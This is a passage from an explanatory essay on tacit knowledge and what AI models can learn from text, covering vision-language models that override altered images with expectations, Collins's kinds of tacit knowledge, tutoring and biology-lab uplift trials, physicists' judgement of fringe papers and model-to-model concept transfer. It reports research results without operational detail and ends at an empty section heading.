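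On unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly. On the test set of 1,392 images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about 76% of their answers were the ones they would have given if the images had not been altered.

| Subject | Example of a change | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a puma | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6% | 93% |
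| Flags | A fourteenth stripe on the US flag | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and xiangqi | A missing piece | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | A tenth row in a Sudoku | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Circles that really do differ in size | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The tasks differ in ways the average doesn't show. The illusions were yes-or-no questions and included unaltered versions, so guessing would score about 50%. Excluding the illusions, the average is about 11%. The researchers invented the grids, so the models can't have memorised them. The expectation in that task came from the surrounding cells.

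People counted the altered animals' legs correctly 94% of the time after seeing a picture for two seconds, but only half the time after seeing it for 0.2 seconds.

Relying on expectation is often sensible. Suppose one dog photo in a million shows a dog with five legs, and the visible evidence in a blurry picture favours five legs over four by 1,000 to 1. Four legs is still 1,000 times more likely. In ordinary photos, grass hides some legs and others overlap, so a model that answers "four" whenever it recognises a dog will nearly always be right, and training on such photos does little to teach it to count. The expectation comes from the fact that dogs really do have four legs, not from a reporting bias, but the model makes a mistake if it relies on that expectation when the picture clearly shows something else.

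Vo and colleagues also tested whether the missing information had reached the model at all. They studied a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, in which one part processes the image and another produces the answer. A simple classifier using only the first part's output could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, and output "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

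The researchers conclude that the image-processing part detects the extra leg and the language part overrides it. That is plausible, but the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples and might have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the legs. The complete model was also weak at counting in general, scoring only 66% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five.

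It's unclear how much of the expectation comes from text and how much from pictures, since dogs usually have four legs in both. Naming the subject in the question lowered accuracy by about five points on average in the two models that Vo and colleagues tested this way. Most of the drop came from the chess pieces, and accuracy on animals didn't change. In other tasks, though, wording alone can change a model's answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives the example of a model filling in a missing word in a caption for a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom. The model answered "nose" after "holding up to her" and "face" after "holding in front of her", although the picture was the same.

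### Do current models still do this?

They do, but less often on a newer and easier test. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Each question offered four possible answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Vo and colleagues.

The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their mistakes on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. A high score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model based its answers on the details of the images.

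Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures from which the researchers had removed a part, such as a leg, and for roughly a quarter to a third of those with a part added.

The main tests had reasoning switched off, which may understate what the models can do. Turning it on in four models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. Warning all 16 models that some images had unrealistic counts added 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to count. In the 14 models whose internals the researchers could adjust, increasing attention to those parts added 3.3 points. These gains suggest that the models had some visual information they weren't using, but each gain is small compared with the 42-point gap.

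The effect of model size varies. Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter version (68% against 53%) and was slightly less accurate. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, except for Gemma 3.

The type of training made a bigger difference in some tasks. Vo and colleagues also tested Moondream-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters that was trained to mark the position of each object it counts. It failed completely on the patterned grids but counted the legs of altered animals correctly 74% of the time, while the five large models averaged 2%. It had to find each leg in the picture to answer, so knowing how many legs a puma normally has was not enough.

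## Skills that experts cannot fully describe

Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but hardly anyone can describe a face well enough for a stranger to do the same. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to support his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". He also wrote about cycling, where a rider who starts to fall steers towards that side. Physics gives a formula for how sharply to turn at a given speed, but few cyclists know it, and it would be little use to a beginner, who has to react in a fraction of a second.

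These examples raise different problems for a model that learns from text. Nobody has written an adequate description of the face, so that information is missing from the text. A good description of cycling exists, and a language model can repeat it, but people can't learn to balance by reading it. A robot with fast sensors and motors could use the formula, so whether text conveys a skill depends partly on who uses the description.

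### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume everybody knows it or don't realise it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life, as children do when they learn how close to stand to a stranger.

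Collins's best-known example of the relational kind comes from the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. He found that no laboratory got one working from written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with people who had built one. The circuit diagrams showed which parts to connect, but not that one of the leads had to be short. A long lead slows the burst of current that the laser needs. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without knowing that it mattered.

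More diagrams would not have helped, because the lines in a circuit diagram show which parts are connected, not how long the wires should be. One sentence from a builder who understood the problem would have been enough, and so might photographs of several lasers that worked and several that didn't. A good engineer might even have worked out the answer from textbooks, which explain how a wire's length affects a rapidly changing current, but only after suspecting that the wire was the problem.

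Written accounts of experiments still have gaps like this. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points to the small decisions and fixes that never reach the methods section. According to Collins and Thorne, scientists learn much of what they need to repeat an experiment from conversations with each other, often beside the equipment. As a field matures, scientists write down some of this knowledge, but never all of it. More text can therefore help with relational tacit knowledge if it is newer or comes from people who have noticed what earlier accounts left out.

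### The doctor and the eye tremor

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes a physician around 1900 who was unusually good at diagnosing syphilis in its early stages. Laboratory tests confirmed his diagnoses, but he couldn't say how he made them. Two other doctors watched him examine patients for several weeks. All three eventually realised that he had been responding to a slight tremor in the patients' eyes.

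The story is an illustration, not good medical evidence. The best-known eye sign of syphilis is a pupil that doesn't react properly to light, and it usually appears late in the disease. But the story is useful for asking what data would have revealed the tremor to someone who wasn't looking for it.

The doctor's notes would not have revealed the cue, because he couldn't write down something he didn't know he had seen. They might have shown that he was using some unrecorded information. Suppose a model could predict the laboratory result correctly for 60% of patients from the symptoms in the notes, while the doctor was right for 90%. The difference would be evidence that a cue was missing, but not of what it was. Notes from ten thousand more patients would make the estimate of that difference more precise without identifying the cue.

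Photographs would not have captured the tremor either, since it is a movement. But a program could have learned to recognise it from close-up films of the patients' eyes and their laboratory test results, even if nobody had a word for it. The program wouldn't have needed the doctor's judgement, because the tests already showed who was ill. An expert's judgements are more valuable where no such test exists, since they may be the only evidence of which films show a sick patient.

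Indirect evidence in other text might also have helped. If patients with the disease had often complained that print seemed to jump when they read, a researcher with enough of their letters might have suspected that it affected their eyes. But patients would have had to notice a slight tremor that trained doctors had overlooked.

### Unexplained does not mean unrecorded

People often leave a record of what they do even when they can't say how they do it. This weakens a common argument, which holds that if experts can't explain a skill, nobody has written it down and no model can learn it. English speakers write "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Nearly every page of English follows the rule, and language models learned it from those pages. Strong chess players can't fully explain how they choose a move, but there are records of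 millions of their games.

To learn a skill from behaviour, a model needs data on both what the expert did and what the expert was responding to. The record of a chess game contains both, because the earlier moves determine the position each player faced. A doctor's files might record a diagnosis but not the tremor that prompted it. A bread recipe contains only the instructions the baker thought worth giving, and leaves out both the feel of the dough and the movements of the baker's hands.

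Even a complete record may fit several explanations. A tutor who opens every reply with praise may have found that it helps children learn, or may be following company policy. The replies would look the same either way. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to see what happens when the policy changes, or what the children learn when the tutor leaves out the praise.

### What GPT-4o inferred from tutors' replies

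Online tutoring is a good case for learning from behaviour, because the tutor and the child communicate only in writing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho and colleagues used 700 short exchanges from maths lessons with primary-school children, each ending with a mistake by the child and a novice tutor's reply. Another research team had asked expert maths teachers how they would have replied to the same mistakes. That team had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to write, and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

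The collection therefore contained both what experts did and what they said about their methods. Cho's team gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. The exchanges were published after GPT-4o's training data ended, so they were not part of that data. The team also asked GPT-4o to write two guides, one without access to the exchanges and one that used them but had to have three steps.

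The team had GPT-4o use each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes. They also asked 456 people who had never tutored maths, most of whom had first read one of the guides, to reply to five mistakes each. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points below experts |
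|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without the exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from the exchanges, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| By GPT-4o, from the exchanges, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The last guide did best. It beat the interview guide by 0.246 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies, and it cut the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more. The guide that GPT-4o wrote without the exchanges did about as well as the interview guide, so ordinary training text had apparently given the model about as much useful advice as the interviews had. The experts' recorded behaviour added something that neither source had supplied.

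With one to three exchanges, GPT-4o's replies scored near or below the experts' and the results were unstable. With more exchanges, the scores rose and then levelled off. When Cho's team repeated the first test with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, none of the guides it wrote improved its replies, and the interview guide did better. A more capable model can therefore extract information from a record of behaviour that a weaker one cannot extract from the same record.

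GPT-4o's guide gave tutors fairly simple advice, which was to acknowledge the child's effort at the start and encourage the child at the end. About 60% of replies from novices who read it opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% from novices who read the guide written without the exchanges. Caring accounted for about three fifths of the 0.246-point advantage over the interview guide. The difference in usefulness between these two guides was not statistically significant in either experiment.

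Encouragement is also something experts can describe. The interviewed tutors had mentioned it, but their guide listed it among ten possible strategies, where a reader could easily overlook it. The exchanges may mainly have shown GPT-4o how often experts encourage children, which people find hard to judge about themselves. That is a real gap in what the experts said, but a much smaller one than in the case of the doctor's tremor.

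A comparison with general advice supports the same conclusion. Cho's team took two sets of teaching tips from university websites, neither specific to maths. Replies based on these tips scored about as well overall as replies based on GPT-4o's best guide. Replies based on the guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness, while replies based on one set of tips scored higher on caring. When GPT-4o could search all 420 exchanges set aside for training, replies based on its guide scored higher overall than those based on either set of tips, again because of their usefulness scores.

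GPT-4o wrote the guide and many of the replies and also did the scoring, so its scores may be biased towards its own style. It scored the replies based on its best guide 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies. As a check, eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores were less reliable on the quality that matters most for teaching. Models from two other companies gave broadly similar results, but no one measured whether the children would have learned more.

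The expert replies in this experiment were elicited data, because the teachers wrote them only when researchers asked. The researchers got more information by asking experts to do the task than by asking them how they did it. This suggests an easy way to collect some tacit knowledge, though it works only for tasks that experts can do at a keyboard.

### Customer-support staff

Some businesses already hold such records. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat. Their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on earlier conversations, giving extra weight to those of the most successful agents. Because agents received the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it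 with those who did not yet have it.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better service. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

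One would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned habits from the best agents and passed them on to the others. The best agents had little to gain from suggestions based on their own past work. But the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents, which would help newcomers most even if it had learned no tacit skill. The study is stronger than the tutoring experiment in one respect, because it measured real work rather than a model's evaluation of sample replies.

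### Written questions about laboratory work

Laboratory biology is a harder case because it requires people to handle equipment and judge what they see. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills by working beside a mentor, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on remembering how things should look or feel. If that is right, a model trained on every biology paper may still be a poor guide for a beginner.

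The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues (2025), tries to measure practical knowledge of this kind in writing. Its 322 questions, some with images, describe problems in virology laboratories and ask what went wrong or what to do next. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen experts averaged 22%, and more recent models have scored between 55% and 61%.

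These scores are strong evidence that models have acquired a lot of relational tacit knowledge. Few textbooks explain how to rescue a failed experiment, but scientists discuss such failures in theses, manuals and online forums, and a model can read far more of these than any one virologist. The scores are much weaker evidence about somatic knowledge, because a written test can include only what experts can put into words.

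### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks related to producing a virus, with no human teaching apart from safety training. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

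| Result | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows no benefit from the models, but it rests on only nine successes. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that, even if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with this completion rate would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the overall trend as positive but not statistically significant.

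More detailed measures did favour the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group reached the step. The model group also succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days earlier. After seeing the data, the researchers decided to analyse all the tasks together, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

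Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, more easily from a demonstration than from text. That explanation is reasonable, but the ratings can't confirm it, because videos may also have been easier to find, easier to trust or more pleasant to use.

### Why good answers did not produce good results

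A beginner with a chatbot can fail because the model is wrong, because the beginner doesn't get the right answer out of the model or doesn't recognise that answer, or because the beginner can't carry out the instructions. Only the last directly concerns bodily skill. Any of the three could explain the difference between the virology test and the trial.

The models were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 members of the model group seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. That looked like a failure of laboratory skill.

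The notebooks were evidence against this. Many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the correct materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and counting only them raises the success rate for the practical part to as much as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice about which materials to use, a choice that takes no manual skill.

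Using the models well was also difficult. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that models quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A virologist might notice such mistakes, but a beginner has little to check them against. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task. Between the second week and the last, the model group came to believe less strongly that models were helping, while the internet group came to believe more strongly that models would have helped.

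The same loss occurs in tasks that require no manual skill. According to Hindustan Times, novices who took the virology test with help from models scored 28%, far below what recent models score alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group, although the chatbot users only had to describe a written case and understand the reply. A model's score when working alone is therefore a poor guide to what people can do with its help.

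Of the 29 people who had made the right choices on the computer, 17 still didn't complete the task. Lack of manual skill probably explains some of these failures, and lack of time may explain others. But more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully without a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult, because scientists traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by working with someone experienced.

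This result counts against the broadest version of Olvera's argument. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment requires, and argue that much of what matters for misuse is basic laboratory skill. They worry that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on inexperience to keep people from causing harm. The trial partly supports both sides, since beginners acquired one supposedly tacit skill in a few weeks, but hardly any completed the whole sequence.

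The results also don't show how much physical skill a model could convey, because no participant had a model that watched them work and corrected their movements. Participants had to notice what was going wrong, describe or photograph it, and then turn the reply into action. Information could be lost at each stage, even if the model knew exactly what an expert would have done.

### Newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit. Any added benefit would probably appear first in the parts of the work that consist of choosing and planning.

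Those parts are still difficult for models when the right decision depends on experience. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. They gave AI agents only the records from before each decision and asked for the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria.

The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the necessary knowledge but didn't see which part of it mattered. The models that overlooked obvious requirements in everyday plans had a similar problem. Training on more biology papers might help little, because scientists usually report the experiments they chose and write less about the ones they rejected. Records like those in *LabBench* might help more, because they show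 what the scientists knew when they decided. But 20 decisions are a small sample, and the scoring treats the laboratory's choice as correct even though another experiment might have been just as good.

Published images also give a selective view of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing tests rely on images that scientists selected for their papers, and these may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous results that scientists see every day. A model trained only on published images could recognize a successful experiment but still misinterpret an ordinary one.

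Scientists' use of AI reflects this difference between desk work and laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Automation may reduce the need for practical skill without teaching it to anyone. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less practical expertise, but people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when some of the equipment failed.

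## Judgement formed in conversation within expert groups

Scientists also have to decide which results to trust and which papers to ignore, and they learn much of this from one another. Harry Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. Physicists would find it harder to write down what makes a claim worth their time than to write down the right length for a laser's lead, partly because their criteria change as they argue.

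### A paper that physicists chose not to study

In a 2014 study, Collins sent a paper to a small group of physicists who work on gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. The main detectors look for these waves by sending laser beams through tubes with the air pumped out. The paper, by a university physics professor, was a radical attack on the idea that such detectors could work. One recipient called it "professionally done" and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists still decided not to follow it up.

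Collins and Thorne list the reasons. Collins supplied the first from his own research on how science works, and the physicists gave the others.

- Their training had directed their attention to other journals and other assumptions.
- Something about the style was wrong, in ways they knew only tacitly.
- They had never heard of the journal or the author, or seen a similar article by him.
- He had little record of scientific achievement.
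- The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited each other.
- It looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause that physicists consider long exhausted.

The physicists knew that this way of choosing could fail, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". They also considered strange ideas from people they respected, as when Joe Weber claimed that one type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

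### Why a model might lack this judgement

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire such judgement by taking part in small groups of experts, mostly through talk. Hardly any of this talk is available to outsiders, and language models learn from writing. Models should therefore lack this judgement at the research frontier, where little has been written about new ideas. The written record is enough for settled questions. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, every model's answer was no.

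The weakest premise is that people can learn this judgement only by taking part. Most of the reasons on the list leave written traces, since anyone can look up where an author has published and who cites a journal. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They reply that physicists would not accept a statistical measure in place of their own sense of relevance, because the measure would rule out every radical idea from the start. They add that nobody can say exactly how much self-citation is too much, and wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, would pass. But this reply is about whether physicists should trust a model's decisions, not whether a model could copy theirs. Physicists also count an unknown name and an unknown journal against a radical newcomer.

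A more serious difficulty is that experts leave almost no trace when they ignore a paper. Collins and Thorne point out that other scientists rarely or never cite most published papers, so a lack of citations doesn't distinguish a paper that experts dismissed from a sound one that nobody needed. A bigger archive would contain more of both, and telling them apart would take other evidence, such as referees' reports.

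The premises about talk and writing describe current practice, which could change. Collins and Thorne count emails between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, so some of the missing talk already exists as private text. They also imagine a model joining a community of physicists and learning from its talk, as Collins did for 45 years. According to *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), Collins, a sociologist, has twice passed as a gravitational-wave expert in a version of the Turing test played between people. He learned that much without training as a physicist, which suggests that access to the conversation matters a great deal. Collins and Thorne think he still lacks something that physicists get from a general apprenticeship in physics, and that a model would also lack it if it heard conversations in no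 particular order.

Their conclusion about models is also untested, because they never gave a model the fringe paper. They infer what models can't do from how models learn. The closest evidence comes from the study with Grote, in which two physicists wrote 11 questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Both topics have a fringe literature, including papers that claim to derive the constant from the golden ratio or from the best way to pack spheres. ChatGPT 5.1 gave mainstream answers, which the physicists marked between 6 and 10 out of 10. Collins and colleagues' explanation is that mainstream science dominates online writing about technical subjects. The result shows that a model can learn from text where an established boundary lies, but not that it would recognise a new and well-written fringe paper.

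A panel of models did worse when asked to write up an invented discovery, a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two noticed that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the detector named in the prompt couldn't have found such a system, because the frequency of the system's gravitational waves would be too low. Insiders may learn about the detector's limits mainly from colleagues, but textbooks cover the mass limit, so a lack of access to conversation can't explain why models missed it. The models were also told to write the paper, which gave them little reason to question the discovery.

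A direct test would be to have models predict which new papers specialists would disregard, before anyone had commented on them. Removing the authors' names and the journals from half of the papers would show whether the predictions depended on the physics or on the author's reputation.

### Learning from recorded decisions

Some group judgements do leave a clear record, such as when a conference accepts a paper or a jury awards a prize. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used such records to measure how much of a group's taste its members could put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts, including research papers, short stories, news articles and computer code, and the decisions people had made about them. They used these to build 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a paper would win a prize.

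The team compared three ways of predicting the decisions. The first used only computer programs that checked features of the text, such as its length. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third and most complete trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the texts, the decisions and the criteria scores. The team also estimated what undiscovered criteria might add, and tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a joke.

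The complete method predicted more than the written criteria did in every field. The criteria accounted for at least 85% of what the complete method could predict in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement (correlation 0.46).

That pattern fits Collins's account, in which a group's standards go beyond anything its members have stated. But it counts against the idea that a model must join the group to learn those standards, since this model learned something from the reviewers' decisions that was missing from the criteria. The decisions are new-channel data because they record what reviewers did.

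Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. Some of it could be prejudice or fashion, which a model can also learn from past decisions. The study also can't show how much of a group's judgement the model failed to learn, because it counts the model's own predictions as 100%. And a conference has to decide on every paper it receives, while the physicists could ignore Collins's paper without telling anyone.

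### Tacit knowledge inside a model

A model that learns from decisions might follow a rule without being able to state it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that this can count as tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of an unstated rule that causes a system's answers. Suppose a model correctly answers many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have memorised each answer separately, or one internal mechanism may produce them all. Davies would count only the shared mechanism as tacit knowledge.

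Researchers can test for a shared mechanism by altering it. Budding relies on a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of GPT-J, an early language model, to make it place a landmark in a different city. Its answers to reworded questions usually changed too, while most of its answers about other subjects stayed the same. If the model had memorised the answers separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

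Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to reworded questions or affected unrelated ones. Other researchers later found that editing different parts of the network worked about as well, so it is uncertain where the mechanism is, or whether it is in one place.

She answers the objection that a model can't have tacit knowledge because it doesn't belong to a group or have a body, but she doesn't show that models have the collective knowledge Collins describes. Many documents state where the Eiffel Tower is, so GPT-J's knowledge of its location isn't evidence about whether physicists' unwritten standards can be learned from text.

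### Passing a concept from one model to another

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a concept one model can convey to another, and whether more capable models convey more. It uses 1,270 concepts that people apply when judging writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Its reconstruction test has four steps.

1. A sender model gets an instruction describing the concept and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
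2. A receiver model sees 30 of the labelled texts, but not the instruction, and writes an instruction that would produce those labels.
3. The sender follows the receiver's instruction on texts that the receiver has not seen.
4. The researchers compare these labels with the ones the sender gave under the original instruction.

Comparing labels is stricter than comparing instructions, because a receiver might produce the right words without having a rule that works on new texts. But comparing labels can also reward a mistake. If the sender labels every long joke as surprising, a receiver that writes "choose the long jokes" will score well.

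The team studied 14 models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters and fitted a curve for each concept. Their threshold was the best models' results on simple rules with known answers, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Group | Concepts | As models became more capable | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 321 | Results reached the threshold | Short patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
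| Rising | 884 | Results were still improving | Features of a whole text, such as whether an invented world is consistent |
| Limited | 65 | Results levelled off below the threshold | A comedian's distinct persona, or parody of a particular voice |

Concepts tied to identity or a social group made up 23% of the limited group and 6% of the others. The researchers connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, since a reader may need to know a community to recognise its in-jokes. However, the 23% represents only about 15 of 65 concepts, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the team left out the most capable model for each concept.

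People often agree about the concepts in the limited group. The team found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of these (76%). For example, three annotators largely agreed about whom a dark-humour meme was mocking. In the other two groups, the team found studies for 679 concepts, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them. So the concepts that are hard for these models are often not the ones people disagree about. However, many of the studies measured only something similar to the concept, and the highest agreement came mostly from trained annotators, whose written guidelines had given them at least some of the concept in words.

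The size of the limited group is also uncertain, ranging from 12 to 273 concepts when the researchers measured the models' capability in other ways. According to the paper's appendix, the curves show how closely each model's labels agree with the consensus of the other models, so a model that understood a concept better than the rest could score worse. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.6, which the team tested as a check. It stayed below the threshold on all 65 limited concepts, but also on 64 of 65 comparison concepts. On the simple rules, it agreed with the other models less than the best of them did, even though it was more accurate.

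Receivers did no better with 90 labelled texts of the same kind than with 30, but a different kind of text helped with many of the humour concepts. The team had measured these on jokes from Reddit, which are often too short to show a persona or a parody of a style. When they switched to published humour pieces and tested a model with 14 billion parameters, transmission improved for 15 of the 17 limited concepts they could compare, while the comparison concepts showed no clear change. Spangher and colleagues conclude that much of this knowledge was relational, and had seemed limited only because the jokes didn't contain what the concepts describe.

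The study measures what one model can convey to another in words, so it is only indirect evidence of what models can learn from data. A model might learn a community's humour from thousands of its conversations and still be unable to explain it, as people often are. The paper includes one rough check on training data, which showed almost no correlation (0.03) between how often a concept's name appears in a large public collection of training text and how soon models mastered the concept. But names such as "active voice" consist of common words, so counting them is a poor measure of how much a model has read about the concept.

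### Do models improve because people write the answers down?

Collins and Thorne accept that better design, size and training can improve models, but they credit many sudden gains to new human writing or to corrections developers make by hand. Their evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem. A contestant knows that one of three boxes, A, B and C, hides a car and the others hide goats. The contestant chooses A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens C and reveals a goat. Switching to B wins the car two times in three.

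In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne suspect that those versions had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch in a new version of the puzzle, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game, and all 20 recommended switching to win the car.

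The researchers then explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and excluded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. All ten remaining respondents considered that a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse. Someone who wants a goat should stay with A, which hides a goat two times in three. One person had the better idea of switching to C, where a goat was already visible.

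The comparison that produced this striking contrast favoured the people. Hearing the original problem first would have made the apocalypse stand out, and people expect a questioner to mention only what is relevant. The models seem to have received only the new question. One of the excluded human replies was just "yes", the same answer the models gave. The puzzle also tests ordinary common sense, so it is weak evidence about judgement within expert groups.

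The result also doesn't show that the models lacked information. They had almost certainly read that goats give milk and that cars need fuel, but they didn't apply it, much as other models overlooked the obvious requirement in everyday plans. Collins and Thorne describe a similar problem, *overshadowing*, in which a famous puzzle's usual answer leads a model to miss a change in the question. They cite a test in which GPT-4o gave a cat a 50% chance of being alive, although the question said the cat was dead when it went into the box. More training text about the original puzzle could make that mistake more likely.

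One of Collins's own trials is hard to reconcile with their explanation. He tried a version with ordinary doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail. ChatGPT answered correctly, and the researchers say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Unless someone had already written about that version, the model must have applied what it had learned to a new case.

Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon solve the apocalypse problem because their paper will have made it familiar. As with LeCun's table, a correct answer from a later model won't show whether they are right, so a better test would use unpublished variations.

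### Original results in mathematics

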